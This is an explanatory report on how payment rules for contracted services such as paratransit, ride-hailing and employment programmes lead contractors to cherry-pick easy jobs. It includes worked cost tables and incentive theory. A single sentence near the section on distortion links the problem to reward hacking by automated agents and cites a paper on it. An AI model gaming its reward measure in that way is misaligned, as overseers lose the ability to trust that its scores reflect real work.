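# Single-metric and blended payment for contracted services, and the cherry-picking of easy work

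## What contractors are paid for, and how they can choose their work

Governments and firms buy many services from outside providers, including bus routes, rides for disabled passengers, help for people looking for work, and medical treatment. The contract has to tie payment to something both sides can count, such as trips, hours, kilometres or people who find a job. But tasks that earn the same payment rarely cost the same to carry out, so a provider with any say over its work has a reason to favour the easier ones. This practice is called cherry-picking, creaming or cream-skimming, among other names.

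A city might pay a company a flat fee per trip to drive disabled passengers, regardless of distance. Suppose the company's dispatcher has one free van and two requests, one for a trip to a nearby pharmacy and one for a trip to a hospital in the next county. She will choose the pharmacy trip because it takes 15 minutes, while the hospital trip would tie up the van for 90, time in which it could earn the fee four or five times. If the contract obliges the company to carry both passengers, she will still do the short trip first, then look for a taxi firm to take the long one or let it run late. She need not be callous to do this, since her employer's income depends on it.

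Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, analyzed a choice similar to hers mathematically. Their driver works for a ride-hailing company such as Uber (where Nazerzadeh held a position), knows the length and pay of each trip in advance, can decline without penalty, and wants the highest average earnings per hour, including waiting time. The driver's best strategy is to accept every trip whose pay divided by its duration is above a certain level. With a flat fee, pay per minute falls as trips get longer, so the driver accepts trips up to some length and declines the rest. With pay proportional to duration, every trip earns the same per minute, and the driver does best by accepting them all.

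That last result holds only while demand is steady. When the model includes surges, drivers earn a multiple of the normal rate during a surge, and each trip keeps the rate that applied when it began. A driver can then gain by refusing long trips in quiet periods and short ones during a surge. Whether a job counts as easy therefore depends on the payment rule and on what else the contractor could do with the time.

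### The terms, and two meanings of "blended"

The *buyer* is the public body or firm that pays for the service, and the *contractor* is the outside provider that does the work. Economists call them the principal and the agent, but in this report "agent" alone means an automated agent. A *payment metric* is a quantity, such as trips, vehicle hours, kilometres, passengers or job placements, that the buyer multiplies by a rate to calculate what it owes. *Marginal cost* is what one more job adds to the contractor's costs. For the dispatcher, this is fuel, the driver's wages and, on a busy morning, the fees the van could have earned elsewhere. *Cherry-picking* is taking or favouring jobs that are easy relative to what they pay.

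Under *single-metric payment* the bill depends on one metric only. *Blended payment* adds up two or more parts, for instance a fixed monthly fee *F*, a rate *a* per hour and a rate *b* per kilometre:

payment = *F* + *a* × hours + *b* × kilometres

The word "blended" can mislead, because it could describe an average rate as well as a mixture of rates. *Accessible Transit Services for All* (Golden, Chia and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Federal Transit Administration, describes both arrangements in paratransit, the door-to-door service that US law requires transit agencies to run for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary buses. Some agencies hire a broker, a company that finds and manages the firms that do the driving. The broker often pays those firms a mixture of rates per hour, per trip and per mile, and passes the bill on to the agency. Sometimes, to save administration,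 the parties work out one average cost per trip across all the firms, and the agency pays that instead.

The price per trip is an average over many kinds of job, and the broker's income depends only on the number of trips. Golden and colleagues report that, in the industry's experience, a broker paid this way makes its profit by hiring firms that charge less than the rate. It also hesitates to take work away from a cheap firm that performs badly, because the broker's own average cost would rise. The same complaint appears in the National Academies' *ADA Paratransit Service Models* (2018), a survey of how American transit agencies organise these rides.

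Only a formula that adds several metrics, each with its own price, counts as blended payment here. TransMilenio, the rapid bus system in Bogotá, pays its operating companies mainly by the bus kilometre and by the customer, according to *BRT Operating Contract Types*, a guide from the Institute for Transportation and Development Policy. The National Academies summarise an earlier paratransit survey in which 14% of systems used such a combination of rates.

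Many transit agencies pay contractors a fixed monthly fee plus a single rate per trip or per hour, an arrangement that fits neither definition neatly. The National Academies explain that the fee protects the contractor if ridership collapses and the agency if ridership jumps. The payment is blended in form, but the contractor receives the fee whichever trips the dispatcher favours. Only the per-trip rate affects her choice between the pharmacy and the hospital, so she chooses as she would if the contractor were paid only per trip.

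### Choosing work without refusing it

Buyers of public services often forbid contractors to refuse work. American paratransit agencies, for example, must serve virtually every trip that an eligible rider requests. A contractor under such a rule can still seek out easy work in at least six ways.

- Individual workers can decline even when their company may not. Most American taxi drivers are independent contractors, and the National Academies' *Use of Taxis in Public Transportation for People with Disabilities* (2016) relays a complaint from interviews with transit agencies and taxi companies: drivers leave disabled riders waiting when a "better ride" comes up.
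- The contractor can pass the job to someone else. Where a paratransit contractor controls which trips go to taxis, the National Academies expect it to assign them in its own interest, which may not be the agency's.
- It can delay. A dispatcher who may not drop the hospital trip can put it last. More generally, contractors on a per-trip rate feel a temptation to cram trips into each van's schedule and let punctuality suffer.
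- It can accept a hard case and then do little for it, which people in employment services call *parking*. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Effective contracting of employment and health services* (2024), a review that RAND Europe carried out for the British ministry, counts creaming and parking among the main costs of paying providers by results. Providers concentrate on the job seekers who look closest to finding work.
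- A bus driver can skip stops. An operator that earns its money by the kilometre receives the same sum whether or not the driver pulls in for a waiting passenger, and pulling in takes time. The temptation follows from the payment rule; how often drivers give in to it is a separate question.
- A company can bid only for easy areas. When a buyer cuts a city into zones and tenders them one by one, nobody has to bid for the sprawling zone with the long trips. The closest evidence comes from cities that license bus operators to run wherever they like: ITDP lists too much service on popular routes at popular times among the results.

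Most of this evidence is testimony from people who run or study such contracts, and it is better evidence that the behaviour occurs than of how common it is. There are some figures on open refusal in ride-hailing. In the survey behind *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024), drivers had rejected an average of 5.9% of requests in the previous week, and 32% of drivers had rejected none. The same group turned down 24% of hypothetical requests. Drivers said they accepted so many real requests because refusals could lower their ratings or lock them out for a time, they needed the income, they had about five seconds to decide, and the request did not show the destination or the fare. Refusing a hypothetical request has no consequences for a driver, so the gap is a rough guide at best, but it is consistent with drivers wanting to choose their work much more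 than their recorded refusals suggest.

Couriers for the big American delivery apps know both the platform's payment and the customer's tip before they accept an order, and on Uber Eats and Instacart they can compare several orders at once. According to *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025), cherry-picking is common among them.

### When choosing is specialisation

Everyone may benefit when a contractor leaves some jobs to others. Paratransit vans save money by carrying several passengers at once, and a long, out-of-the-way trip that can't be combined with others wastes that capacity. Transit agencies therefore deliberately send such trips to taxis, along with overflow at peak times and trips at quiet hours. In a survey of more than 30 agencies cited by the National Academies, taxis and other vehicles outside the dedicated fleet cost $14 to $16 per passenger trip, compared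 with $23 to $24 for the dedicated fleet, although part of the difference may come from taxi companies' cheaper vehicles and lower overheads. Agencies that contract directly with taxi firms usually pay by distance, so a long hospital trip that a van dispatcher wants to avoid can be good business for a taxi driver.

Whether such a transfer is specialisation or cherry-picking depends on whether the party that ends up with the hard jobs is paid enough to cover them. It also helps if whoever makes the transfer has no stake in the result. The National Academies find planned use of taxis much more common where the agency, an independent call centre or a true broker does the scheduling, because none of them profits from keeping the attractive trips. However, staff at transit agencies that operate their own vans can be strongly biased against taxis and give them only the "unattractive" trips.

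A proper price for a wheelchair taxi trip has to account for the extra expense and time involved. A new taxi with a ramp cost as much as $49,000 in 2010, when the typical taxi was a used saloon car worth about $5,000, and each passenger who uses a wheelchair takes longer to serve. San Francisco pays for some of this separately from the metered fare. *Ramp Taxi Availability*, from the city's transport agency (SFMTA), describes a scheme that normally pays drivers an extra $15 for each wheelchair trip that starts in an outlying district. SFMTA's notice to drivers, *FACTS FOR SF TAXI DRIVERS ABOUT TRIPS & INCENTIVES FOR SF*, forbids them to run the meter while they secure a wheelchair, on the ground that the incentives already cover that time. Whether the incentives are large enough depends on what the work costs the driver.

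The National Academies accept taxis without ramps in a paratransit system only if the system as a whole gives riders who need an accessible vehicle the same level of service, including punctuality. Even if the van company and the taxi company divide the work in a way that suits them both, those riders may still get the late pickups.

### Who bears the harm

If hard jobs don't pay a fair price, the person who needs the service suffers first. The rider waits, or the job seeker attends a monthly appointment where nothing happens. Other workers suffer next. Garg and Nazerzadeh point out that drivers who strategically reject requests raise their earnings at the expense of drivers who don't, because the rejected requests are passed on to drivers who accept them. By the same logic, a conscientious contractor working alongside choosy ones gets a more expensive mix of jobs for the same rate, and may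 look inefficient by comparison.

Cherry-picking eventually harms the buyer too. According to *Ride Acceptance Behaviour Investigation of Ride-sourcing Drivers Through Agent-based Simulation* (2023), low acceptance on ride-hailing platforms leaves more requests unfilled and travellers waiting longer, and eventually reduces the platform's profit and the drivers' income. A public buyer has no profit to lose, but it has to find someone else to carry the passengers its contractor left behind, usually at short notice and after paying for the easy trips.

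### The buyer's task, in order

Golden and colleagues advise transit agencies to match the payment method, performance requirements and monitoring to the way they have organised a service. No single combination is right everywhere. The process for finding a suitable one is roughly as follows.

1. List the kinds of job. The buyer sorts them by whatever changes their cost: distance, district, time of day, whether the passenger uses a wheelchair, how long a job seeker has been out of work.

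2. Cost each kind. Golden and colleagues recommend that agencies make bidders itemise their costs and state their assumptions, such as how many trips they expect a van to complete in an hour. A single simple rate with no figures behind it makes bids easy to compare, and the National Academies warn that this convenience can backfire.

3. Test the payment rule against the list. If the rule pays less for some kind of job than that job's marginal cost, the contractor will want to avoid it, and the buyer can add a surcharge or a second metric. Remedies have side effects. In the Department for Work and Pensions review, paying different amounts for different groups of clients and specifying the service in more detail both reduce gaming, but they also limit providers' flexibility and their room to innovate.

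4. Decide who assigns the work. A *turn-key contractor*, which takes the bookings, makes the schedules, dispatches the vans and drives them, has every opportunity to choose. A company that drives routes which someone else has drawn up has far fewer. New York City's transit agency used several turn-key contractors until 1995, found their performance difficult to monitor, and moved bookings and scheduling into one call centre, partly to make sure that no rider was denied a trip.

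5. Monitor whatever the payment leaves out. With a per-trip rate that means late pickups, long rides and missed trips. With a rate per *revenue hour*, an hour in which a vehicle is in service for passengers, it means hours that the contractor schedules and nobody needs. Many buyers watch without attaching money to what they see: in the national survey by Golden and colleagues, 72% of agencies had contract goals for the number of trips per revenue hour, but only 10% offered a bonus for productivity and 14% imposed a penalty.

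## Working out which jobs a payment rule makes worth taking

To test a payment rule, a buyer compares what each kind of job pays with what it adds to the contractor's costs. The difference is the job's *margin*. A contractor with vans and drivers to spare does best to take every job with a positive margin and no others. When requests outnumber vans, the contractor does best to rank those jobs by margin per hour and work down the list until the hours run out, because a van that is out on one job can't do another.

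In both cases, a job is worth taking if it pays more than its marginal cost, including whatever the van could have earned elsewhere. Drivers in Garg and Nazerzadeh's ride-hailing model set their cut-off for accepting trips in the same way. The cut-off can be lower than the best hourly pay on offer, because a driver who accepts only the best trips spends more of the day waiting without pay.

Marginal cost also depends on how far ahead the contractor is looking. Once a driver has started her shift, the contractor owes her wages whether she drives or not, so one more trip costs only fuel and wear. When the contractor decides how many drivers to hire for next year, marginal cost includes wages too. A contractor may therefore willingly accept a long trip on a slow afternoon but still arrange its business to attract as few long trips as possible. The longer view matters more for choosing a payment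 rule, because contracts run for years.

### Three jobs and four payment rules

*Paratransit Cost Allocation*, a guide by the transport consultant Yaffe, divides the costs of door-to-door transport into three groups. Drivers' wages, benefits and training rise with hours of service. Fuel, tyres, parts and mechanics' time rise with miles. Rent, insurance, vehicle leases, managers and dispatchers depend on how many vehicles the firm needs at its busiest time. The costs that rise with hours and miles are enough to show how payment rules work.

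In this invented example, an hour of van and driver costs the contractor $40, and a mile costs $0.80. The buyer's passengers make three kinds of request.

| Job | Share of requests | Time | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short trip | 50% | 20 minutes | 3 miles | $15.73 |
| B: long trip | 20% | 60 minutes | 18 miles | $54.40 |
| C: short trip with wheelchair boarding | 30% | 40 minutes | 3 miles | $29.07 |

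Carrying 100 passengers in these proportions takes about 57 hours and 600 miles and costs the contractor $2,747. The buyer is willing to pay $3,000, or $30 a request on average. It could pay this in many ways, including these four, which leave the contractor with very different margins on each job.

| Payment rule | Margin on A | Margin on B | Margin on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 a trip | $14.27 | −$24.40 | $0.93 |
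| $5 a mile | −$0.73 | $35.60 | −$14.07 |
| $52.94 an hour | $1.91 | −$1.46 | $6.23 |
| $44.47 an hour plus $0.80 a mile | $1.49 | $4.47 | $2.98 |

At $30 a trip, a contractor that carries everybody makes $253 in profit per 100 requests. If it avoids all the B trips, it gives up $600 in fees but saves $1,088 in costs, so its profit rises to $741. The buyer still pays $30 for each trip it receives, so nothing on the invoice looks wrong.

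Paying by the mile reverses the contractor's preferences. Job B becomes the most profitable, while the contractor loses a little on job A and $14.07 on each wheelchair passenger, because those trips take a lot of time but cover few miles. A contractor that carried only B trips would make $712.

An hourly rate comes much closer to the cost of each job, because time accounts for most of that cost in all three. It underpays only job B, where the van covers 18 miles in the hour, more than the rate allows for.

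The blend of hours and miles removes the problem. The $0.80 a mile exactly covers the contractor's mileage costs, and the $44.47 an hour exceeds its hourly costs by $4.47, so every job earns $4.47 an hour above costs. Job B still brings in more than job A, but it takes three times as long.

Equal hourly margins matter most when vans are scarce. Suppose the contractor has only 28 van hours for those 100 requests, about half of what it needs. At $30 a trip, A earns $42.80 an hour and C only $1.40, so the contractor does all 50 A trips and 17 of the C trips, leaving 13 wheelchair passengers and all the long trips unserved. It makes $729, compared with about $125 if it had carried passengers in the same proportions as the requests. Under the blend it makes about $125 whichever passengers it carries, so the buyer can ask it to put the most urgent first without costing it anything.

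### Why the number of parts matters less than what they follow

Blending two metrics does not by itself make every job worth taking. Suppose the per-trip rule penalises long trips and the per-mile rule penalises short ones, so the buyer combines them and pays $15 a trip plus $2.50 a mile. This also averages $30 a request. Job A now earns $6.77 and job B earns $5.60, so long trips are worth taking. But job C loses $6.57, because neither trips nor miles reflect the 40 minutes it takes. The contractor now has a reason to avoid passengers who use wheelchairs instead of passengers who live far away.

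The hours-and-miles blend works because each rate is tied to something that affects cost. A simple way to check a proposed blend is to divide each job's margin by its hours and see whether the results are roughly equal. If some are much lower than others, the contractor will want to avoid those jobs when it is busy, and it will always want to avoid jobs with a negative result.

The mileage rate doesn't have to match the cost of a mile exactly. If that cost rises from $0.80 to $1 and the buyer doesn't adjust its rate, job B's margin falls to $0.87. The job starts to lose money at about $1.05 a mile. A long contract therefore needs a clause that links the mileage rate to the price of fuel, but the rate doesn't have to change every week.

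Garg and Nazerzadeh find a similar tolerance when a fixed sum per trip is added to a rate per minute. Short trips then pay more per minute than long ones, as they do under a flat fee. With steady demand, though, a driver still does best to accept every trip if the fixed sum is no more than the per-minute rate would pay over an average wait for the next request. At $50 an hour and an average wait of six minutes, that limit is $5. Up to that limit, a driver who holds out for a shorter trip loses at least as much by waiting as the shorter trip gains them. A larger sum may also be safe, depending on the mix of trips.

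### Slow trips, fixed fees and peak hours

If the buyer pays for the time a trip actually takes, the contractor has no reason to hurry. At $52.94 an hour, a van parked with its engine off costs the contractor $40 an hour and makes a profit of $12.94, which is more per hour than any of the three jobs. The blend reduces the gain from dawdling to $4.47 an hour, the same as for useful work, but a contractor with too little to do will still want to prolong jobs. Taxi drivers can do the same by taking a roundabout route, a practice economists were modelling by the early 1980s.

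The usual remedy is to pay for each trip's *expected* time and distance, which the buyer calculates in advance. A contractor that finishes job A in 15 minutes still receives $17.22, and its margin rises from $1.49 to $4.82, but it also bears the cost if traffic is bad.

Expected times have to include the extra time some passengers need. If the buyer's routing software uses only the map, it will estimate 20 minutes for both A and C, since both trips cover three miles. Job C then pays $17.22 and costs $29.07. The contractor now loses almost $12 on each such trip, under a rule that looked fair to wheelchair users when the buyer paid for actual time. The buyer needs boarding times from its own records, and has to keep them separate from driving times.

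Combining a fixed fee with a low variable rate creates a different problem. Say the contractor receives $1,500 for a period in which the buyer expects 100 requests, plus $15 a trip. If all 100 requests arrive and the contractor serves them all, it gets $3,000, as before. But the $15 doesn't cover the cost of any trip, so the contractor loses $0.73 on A, $14.07 on C and $39.40 on B. It would profit most by carrying nobody and keeping the $1,500. It can't do that openly, but it saves money whenever a passenger gives up and stays at home. A doctor who receives a yearly sum for each patient and a small fee for each visit has the same incentive to discourage visits.

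Fixed payments belong in a blend when the contractor has fixed costs to cover, such as Yaffe's third group of costs, which depends on the number of vehicles needed at the busiest time. If keeping a van costs $90 a day on top of the $40 an hour, and the average van works ten hours a day, the buyer could cover the $90 by adding $9 to the hourly rate. An extra midday hour on an existing van would then bring in $9 of profit, but an extra van for three hours in the morning peak would bring in only $27 towards its $90 cost. The contractor would look for midday work and resist adding vans at the peak, when passengers need them most. If the buyer instead pays $90 a day for each van the peak requires and leaves the hourly rate alone, the contractor has no reason to prefer midday work to peak work.

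Yaffe recommends charging fixed costs only to peak service for much the same reason. Midday trips add nothing to rent or insurance, and a lower price can attract more of them. He notes an exception for evening and weekend hours outside the present timetable, which need extra supervisors and so raise fixed costs.

Pay is harder to set when demand changes from hour to hour. A driver who takes an hour-long trip just before a rush can miss part of it, and one who takes a short trip during the rush may not have time for another before it ends. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that adding a flat bonus to a time rate during busy periods only partly solves this. If the bonus and the rate are out of balance, drivers accept very short trips for the bonus and very long ones to lock in the busy-period rate, but turn down those in between. The prices that work in their model pay more per minute for short trips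 than for long ones during a surge, and Uber moved in that direction when it replaced its surge multiplier with a dollar amount added to each fare.

Sometimes a buyer can't equalise the margins. *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (2021) studies drivers queuing for trips when operational constraints keep some trips more lucrative than others. Its mechanism uses waiting time to offset the difference. The platform shows drivers the destination and earnings, lets them decline freely, and passes a declined trip gradually down the queue, choosing partly at random who sees it next. A driver near the front can hold out for a good trip, while one further back may accept a poor trip to avoid the wait. In simulations, this produced more completed trips, more revenue and less variation in drivers' earnings than offering each trip strictly to the driver at the front.

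### Effort that the buyer can't measure

Besides deciding whether to take a job, the contractor decides how well to do it. A driver can walk a passenger to her door or leave her at the kerb, and an invoice for hours and miles looks the same either way.

The best-known analysis of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in whatever the tests covered, at the expense of curiosity and clear writing, and argued for a fixed salary instead. The paper uses a model to work out when the opponents are right.

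In its simplest form a contractor divides its effort between two tasks. It chooses effort *e*₁ on the first and *e*₂ on the second, at a cost to itself that rises with both. The buyer can't see effort directly, only a measure of each task that is accurate on average but contains random error. Payment is linear:

payment = *F* + *a*₁ × measure of task 1 + *a*₂ × measure of task 2

The fixed sum *F* divides the gains between buyer and contractor but has no effect on effort. The contractor adds effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it earned. So *a*₁ and *a*₂ equal the marginal costs of effort on tasks 1 and 2, respectively.

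The result depends on how the tasks interact. Tasks are *substitutes* if more work on one makes work on the other more burdensome, as when both tire the same driver. In the extreme case, the contractor cares only about total effort, so an hour of one task is as burdensome as an hour of the other. The contractor will then willingly divide its time between them only if an extra hour of either earns the same. This is the *equal-return condition*. The three-job example is a special case in which van hours take the place of effort, and the contractor will willingly spread them over all three jobs only when every hour earns $4.47.

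If the buyer can't measure task 2, it has to set *a*₂ at zero. The equal-return condition then requires *a*₁ to be zero too, or the contractor will put all its effort into task 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear payment is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom penalise delays, even though homeowners hate them, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, but a homeowner who paid for speed might get faster work that was less courteous and careful. They acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that homeowners change their minds about the design so often that a deadline would mean little.

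The proof relies on the contractor doing some work without any incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the buyer asks. This is more plausible for a teacher than for a transport company with shareholders, although a company that hopes to renew its contract has some reason to act the same way.

Most tasks are only partial substitutes, and for those the damage is gradual. Suppose effort costs the contractor ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + 0.5*e*₁*e*₂. The last term makes the tasks compete. Suppose also that the contractor takes some pride in task 2, worth 0.6 to it for each unit of effort, and that the buyer can measure only task 1. The contractor chooses its effort so that

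*a*₁ = *e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ and 0.6 = *e*₂ + 0.5*e*₁

The table gives the solutions for several rates. Its last column is the total gain to both sides, which equals the value of the work minus the cost of effort plus the contractor's satisfaction. This assumes that a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the buyer.

| Rate on task 1 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
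| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.48 |

Raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts effort on the unmeasured task by two-thirds, and at 1.2 the contractor abandons it. Total effort keeps rising, and a buyer watching only the measured task would consider the incentive a great success. The best rate is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If a unit of the unmeasured task were worth 2 to the buyer, an incentive for the measured task would not be worth paying.

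Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best rate for such cases:

*a*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ [1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the buyer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other. The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value of the other work it displaces. In the example, that is 1 − 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The denominator lowers the payment rate further if the contractor dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure contains random error (*σ*²).

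If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the subtraction becomes an addition. A contractor that maintains its vans well probably finds it easier to be punctual, so a buyer who can measure only punctuality can reward it generously without worrying about maintenance.

The buyer can also use the formula to calculate what better measurement is worth. If the buyer in the example could measure both tasks accurately and paid 1 for each, the total gain would rise from 0.81 to 1.31. A second metric is therefore worth having if it costs less than 0.5 to collect.

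When measurement is impossible or too expensive, the buyer can restrict what else the contractor may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the temptation to do other things, and that rules against private business on company time make most sense where performance is hard to measure. A transit agency could likewise forbid a contractor to use its vans for private hire during contract hours. The buyer can also divide the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best division gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. They concede that some tasks can't be separated, and driving fast and driving gently are surely among them.

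The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but doesn't prove it. A study of the electronic components industry found that firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where they had trouble measuring each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer another possible reason, that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products. They also cite the big hamburger chains, which gave franchisees at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay. They argue that a franchisee will look after the restaurant because he or she owns its long-term value, whereas a manager on commission might run it down.

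### Measures that point the wrong way

A buyer can measure something precisely and still be measuring the wrong thing. The economist George Baker made this problem central to his work on incentives, starting with a 1992 article. Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise an early version of the argument, in which the contractor knows more than the buyer about the circumstances of each job. The measure tracks the value of the work better in some circumstances than in others, so the contractor puts its effort where the measure responds most, and the buyer does better to weaken the incentive.

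Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. *Risk* is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the contractor's control. *Distortion* is how much the effort that raises the measure differs from the effort that creates value. An odometer has very little error, but it doesn't measure whether the passenger arrived on time. A monthly survey of 20 randomly chosen passengers may come close to measuring what the buyer cares about but still fluctuate from month to month.

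Suppose that two kinds of effort, speed and care, are equally valuable to the buyer and cost the contractor the same, and that doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. If payment depends on a measure that responds only to speed, the buyer can secure at most half of the possible gain, even with no random error and the best possible rate. A higher rate would buy extra speed for more than it is worth. If the measure also responds to care, but half as strongly as to speed, the buyer can secure 90% of the possible gain. Adding a second metric that is far from perfect may therefore secure most of the gain that a perfect one would.

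A longer period of service reduces risk, but it doesn't reduce distortion in the same way. Over a year, lucky and unlucky months tend to cancel out, but a contractor that neglects care because nobody pays for it will keep neglecting it. The problem also arises with automated agents, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this line of work to the reward functions that score them.

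### The case for keeping it simple

Risk is the traditional reason not to correct one metric's distortions by adding many more metrics. A contractor that dislikes risk wants compensation for income that depends on chance, and each incentive adds to that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that part of this cost arises as soon as the buyer introduces an incentive, however little effort it wants. In the example above, any rate on task 1 up to 0.3 produces no effort. To get even a little, the buyer has to set a rate above 0.3, which exposes the contractor to all the random error that comes with that rate.

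The risk that incentive pay places on a contractor may not matter much in practice. If risk were the main obstacle to incentive pay, firms in unpredictable businesses would use less of it. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews the evidence on executives, sharecroppers and franchises and finds little support for this prediction, and some of the studies find the opposite. A small taxi firm with a bank loan may still care a lot about a bad month, but a buyer shouldn't assume that risk alone justifies a crude payment rule.

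Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a newer argument for simple payment rules. The buyer in the paper knows what each level of effort produces on average, but not how the results vary around that average, and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Zuo proves that for any payment rule, some linear rule guarantees the buyer at least as much.

The expected bill under a linear rule depends only on averages. A bonus for every month in which at least 95% of trips are punctual also depends on how performance varies from month to month. A contractor that achieves 94% every month never earns it, while one that alternates between 88% and 100% has the same average and earns it half the time. A buyer who knows only the average can't tell what the bonus will cost or what behaviour it will encourage. Zuo builds on a 2015 result by Carroll, who reached a similar conclusion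 for a buyer who doesn't know everything the contractor can do.

Zuo's theorem is a good argument against thresholds, bonuses and sliding scales, but not against blended payment, because its linear rule has a separate rate for each task. The theorem also assumes that the buyer judges a contract solely by its worst case. A public body with years of trip records may know enough to be less cautious.

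Administrative cost is a more practical objection. Every metric needs a definition, a way of recording it and somebody to check the records, and each one is another thing the parties can dispute. Workers also have to understand the rule for it to affect what they do. Garg and Nazerzadeh prefer a fixed sum plus time and distance rates to more exact formulas partly because a platform can explain the simpler rule to drivers and show the surge payment on a map.

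How much a simpler rule costs depends on which metric the buyer keeps. In the three-job example, replacing the $52.94 hourly rate with the full blend means auditing miles as well as hours. If the contractor has spare vans, avoiding the long trips under the hourly rate gains it only $29 per 100 requests, about 1% of the bill. A duty to carry everyone and a few spot checks may prevent this more cheaply than reading odometers. If the contractor has only 28 van hours to allocate, choosing the best-paid jobs under the hourly rate earns it about $108 more than taking passengers as they come, and recording the miles begins to look worthwhile. At $30 a trip, the contractor gains $488 by avoiding the long trips even when it has plenty of vans.

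## Paying for door-to-door trips for disabled passengers

American transit agencies have to pay for the same short, long and wheelchair trips as the buyer in the three-job example, but their contractors may not openly refuse anyone. The vans also carry several passengers at once, so the cost of a trip depends on who else is travelling. An 18-mile ride costs almost nothing if the van is already going that way but, at the example's prices, more than $50 if it isn't.

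### What the law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires transit agencies to provide paratransit comparable to their bus service. The Honolulu City Auditor's *Audit of the City's Paratransit Service* (2016) lists the main duties. The agency must serve trips that start and end within three-quarters of a mile of a bus route, whenever the buses are running, for no more than twice the bus fare. A rider who books the day before can ask for any time, and the agency may move the pick-up by up to an hour. It can't keep a waiting list, put a trip to work ahead of a trip to the shops, or follow any "operational pattern or practice" that significantly limits how much service riders get.

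That last duty covers more than refusals. If a contractor regularly leaves long trips until last, the agency could be in breach even if every passenger eventually gets a ride.

In 2015, a paratransit trip in King County, which includes Seattle, cost $52.88, compared with $4.28 for an ordinary bus trip, according to the King County Auditor's Office. Golden and colleagues put the national average cost of a paratransit trip at $13.76 in 1999 and $32.74 in 2012, when riders made 106 million trips.

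Half of the 203 agencies surveyed ran the whole service with their own staff, and a quarter hired a single turn-key contractor. At another 21%, a broker or call centre assigned trips to several *carriers*, the firms that supply drivers and usually vans. Most carriers run a *dedicated fleet*, vehicles used only for this service. Of the agencies that used contractors, 42% also sent some trips to taxis or similar firms, which have other customers.

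### Who draws up the schedule

Golden and colleagues advise agencies to settle who controls the schedule and then choose a payment metric to suit. The table condenses their advice.

| Contractor's job | Payment | What the agency should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-key, with a rate per trip | Monthly fee plus the rate | Late and missed trips, no-shows, time on board |
| Turn-key, with a rate per revenue hour | Monthly fee plus the rate | Number of van hours, trips per hour |
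| Drives runs that others have scheduled | Monthly fee plus a rate per revenue hour | Driver turnover, whether every run leaves on time |
| Runs the call centre only | Monthly fee plus a rate per trip | Telephone waits, trips per hour, punctuality, time on board |
| Taxi firm | Rate per trip or per mile | Punctuality, missed trips, time on board |
| Broker | Agreed budget, with carriers' bills passed on | All of the above |

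A turn-key contractor paid per trip wants to run as few vans as possible and keep them full. Once a van is on the road, an extra passenger brings in the whole fee and adds only a few minutes and a little fuel. The detour lengthens the ride for passengers already on board, and if something goes wrong, there is no spare van.

Paid by the hour, the same contractor would rather run more vans with fewer people in each. Suppose the agency pays $60 an hour. At two trips an hour, 100 trips take 50 hours and cost $3,000. At one and a half trips an hour, they take about 67 hours and cost $4,000. Passengers may prefer the emptier vans, so complaints may not alert the agency.

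A carrier that only drives can't do either of these things, because someone else decides how many hours it works and whom it picks up. An hourly rate suits it well. The National Academies add that wages make up most of a carrier's costs and depend on hours, so a firm bidding for hourly work takes less risk and can price its bid more accurately. The agency still has to closely control the number of hours.

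Agencies currently tend to pay by the hour. In the National Academies' survey of 29 mostly large agencies, four times as many paid for dedicated vans by the hour as by the trip, and 40% combined a monthly fee with a variable rate. More than twice as many reimbursed fuel separately as included it in the rate. Separate reimbursement protects the carrier from rising fuel prices. It also works as a rough second metric, because a long trip loses money under a pure hourly rate due to the miles driven, and the reimbursement covers much of the cost of those miles.

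This advice rests mostly on experience. Golden and colleagues base their claims about the tendencies of turn-key contractors on what people in the industry have seen, and the National Academies drew on a literature review, their survey and their research team's knowledge. Neither measured the effect of changing only the payment rule, which agencies rarely do. Honolulu, for example, moved from per-trip to hourly rates in 1992, when it also transferred the service to a new transit authority.

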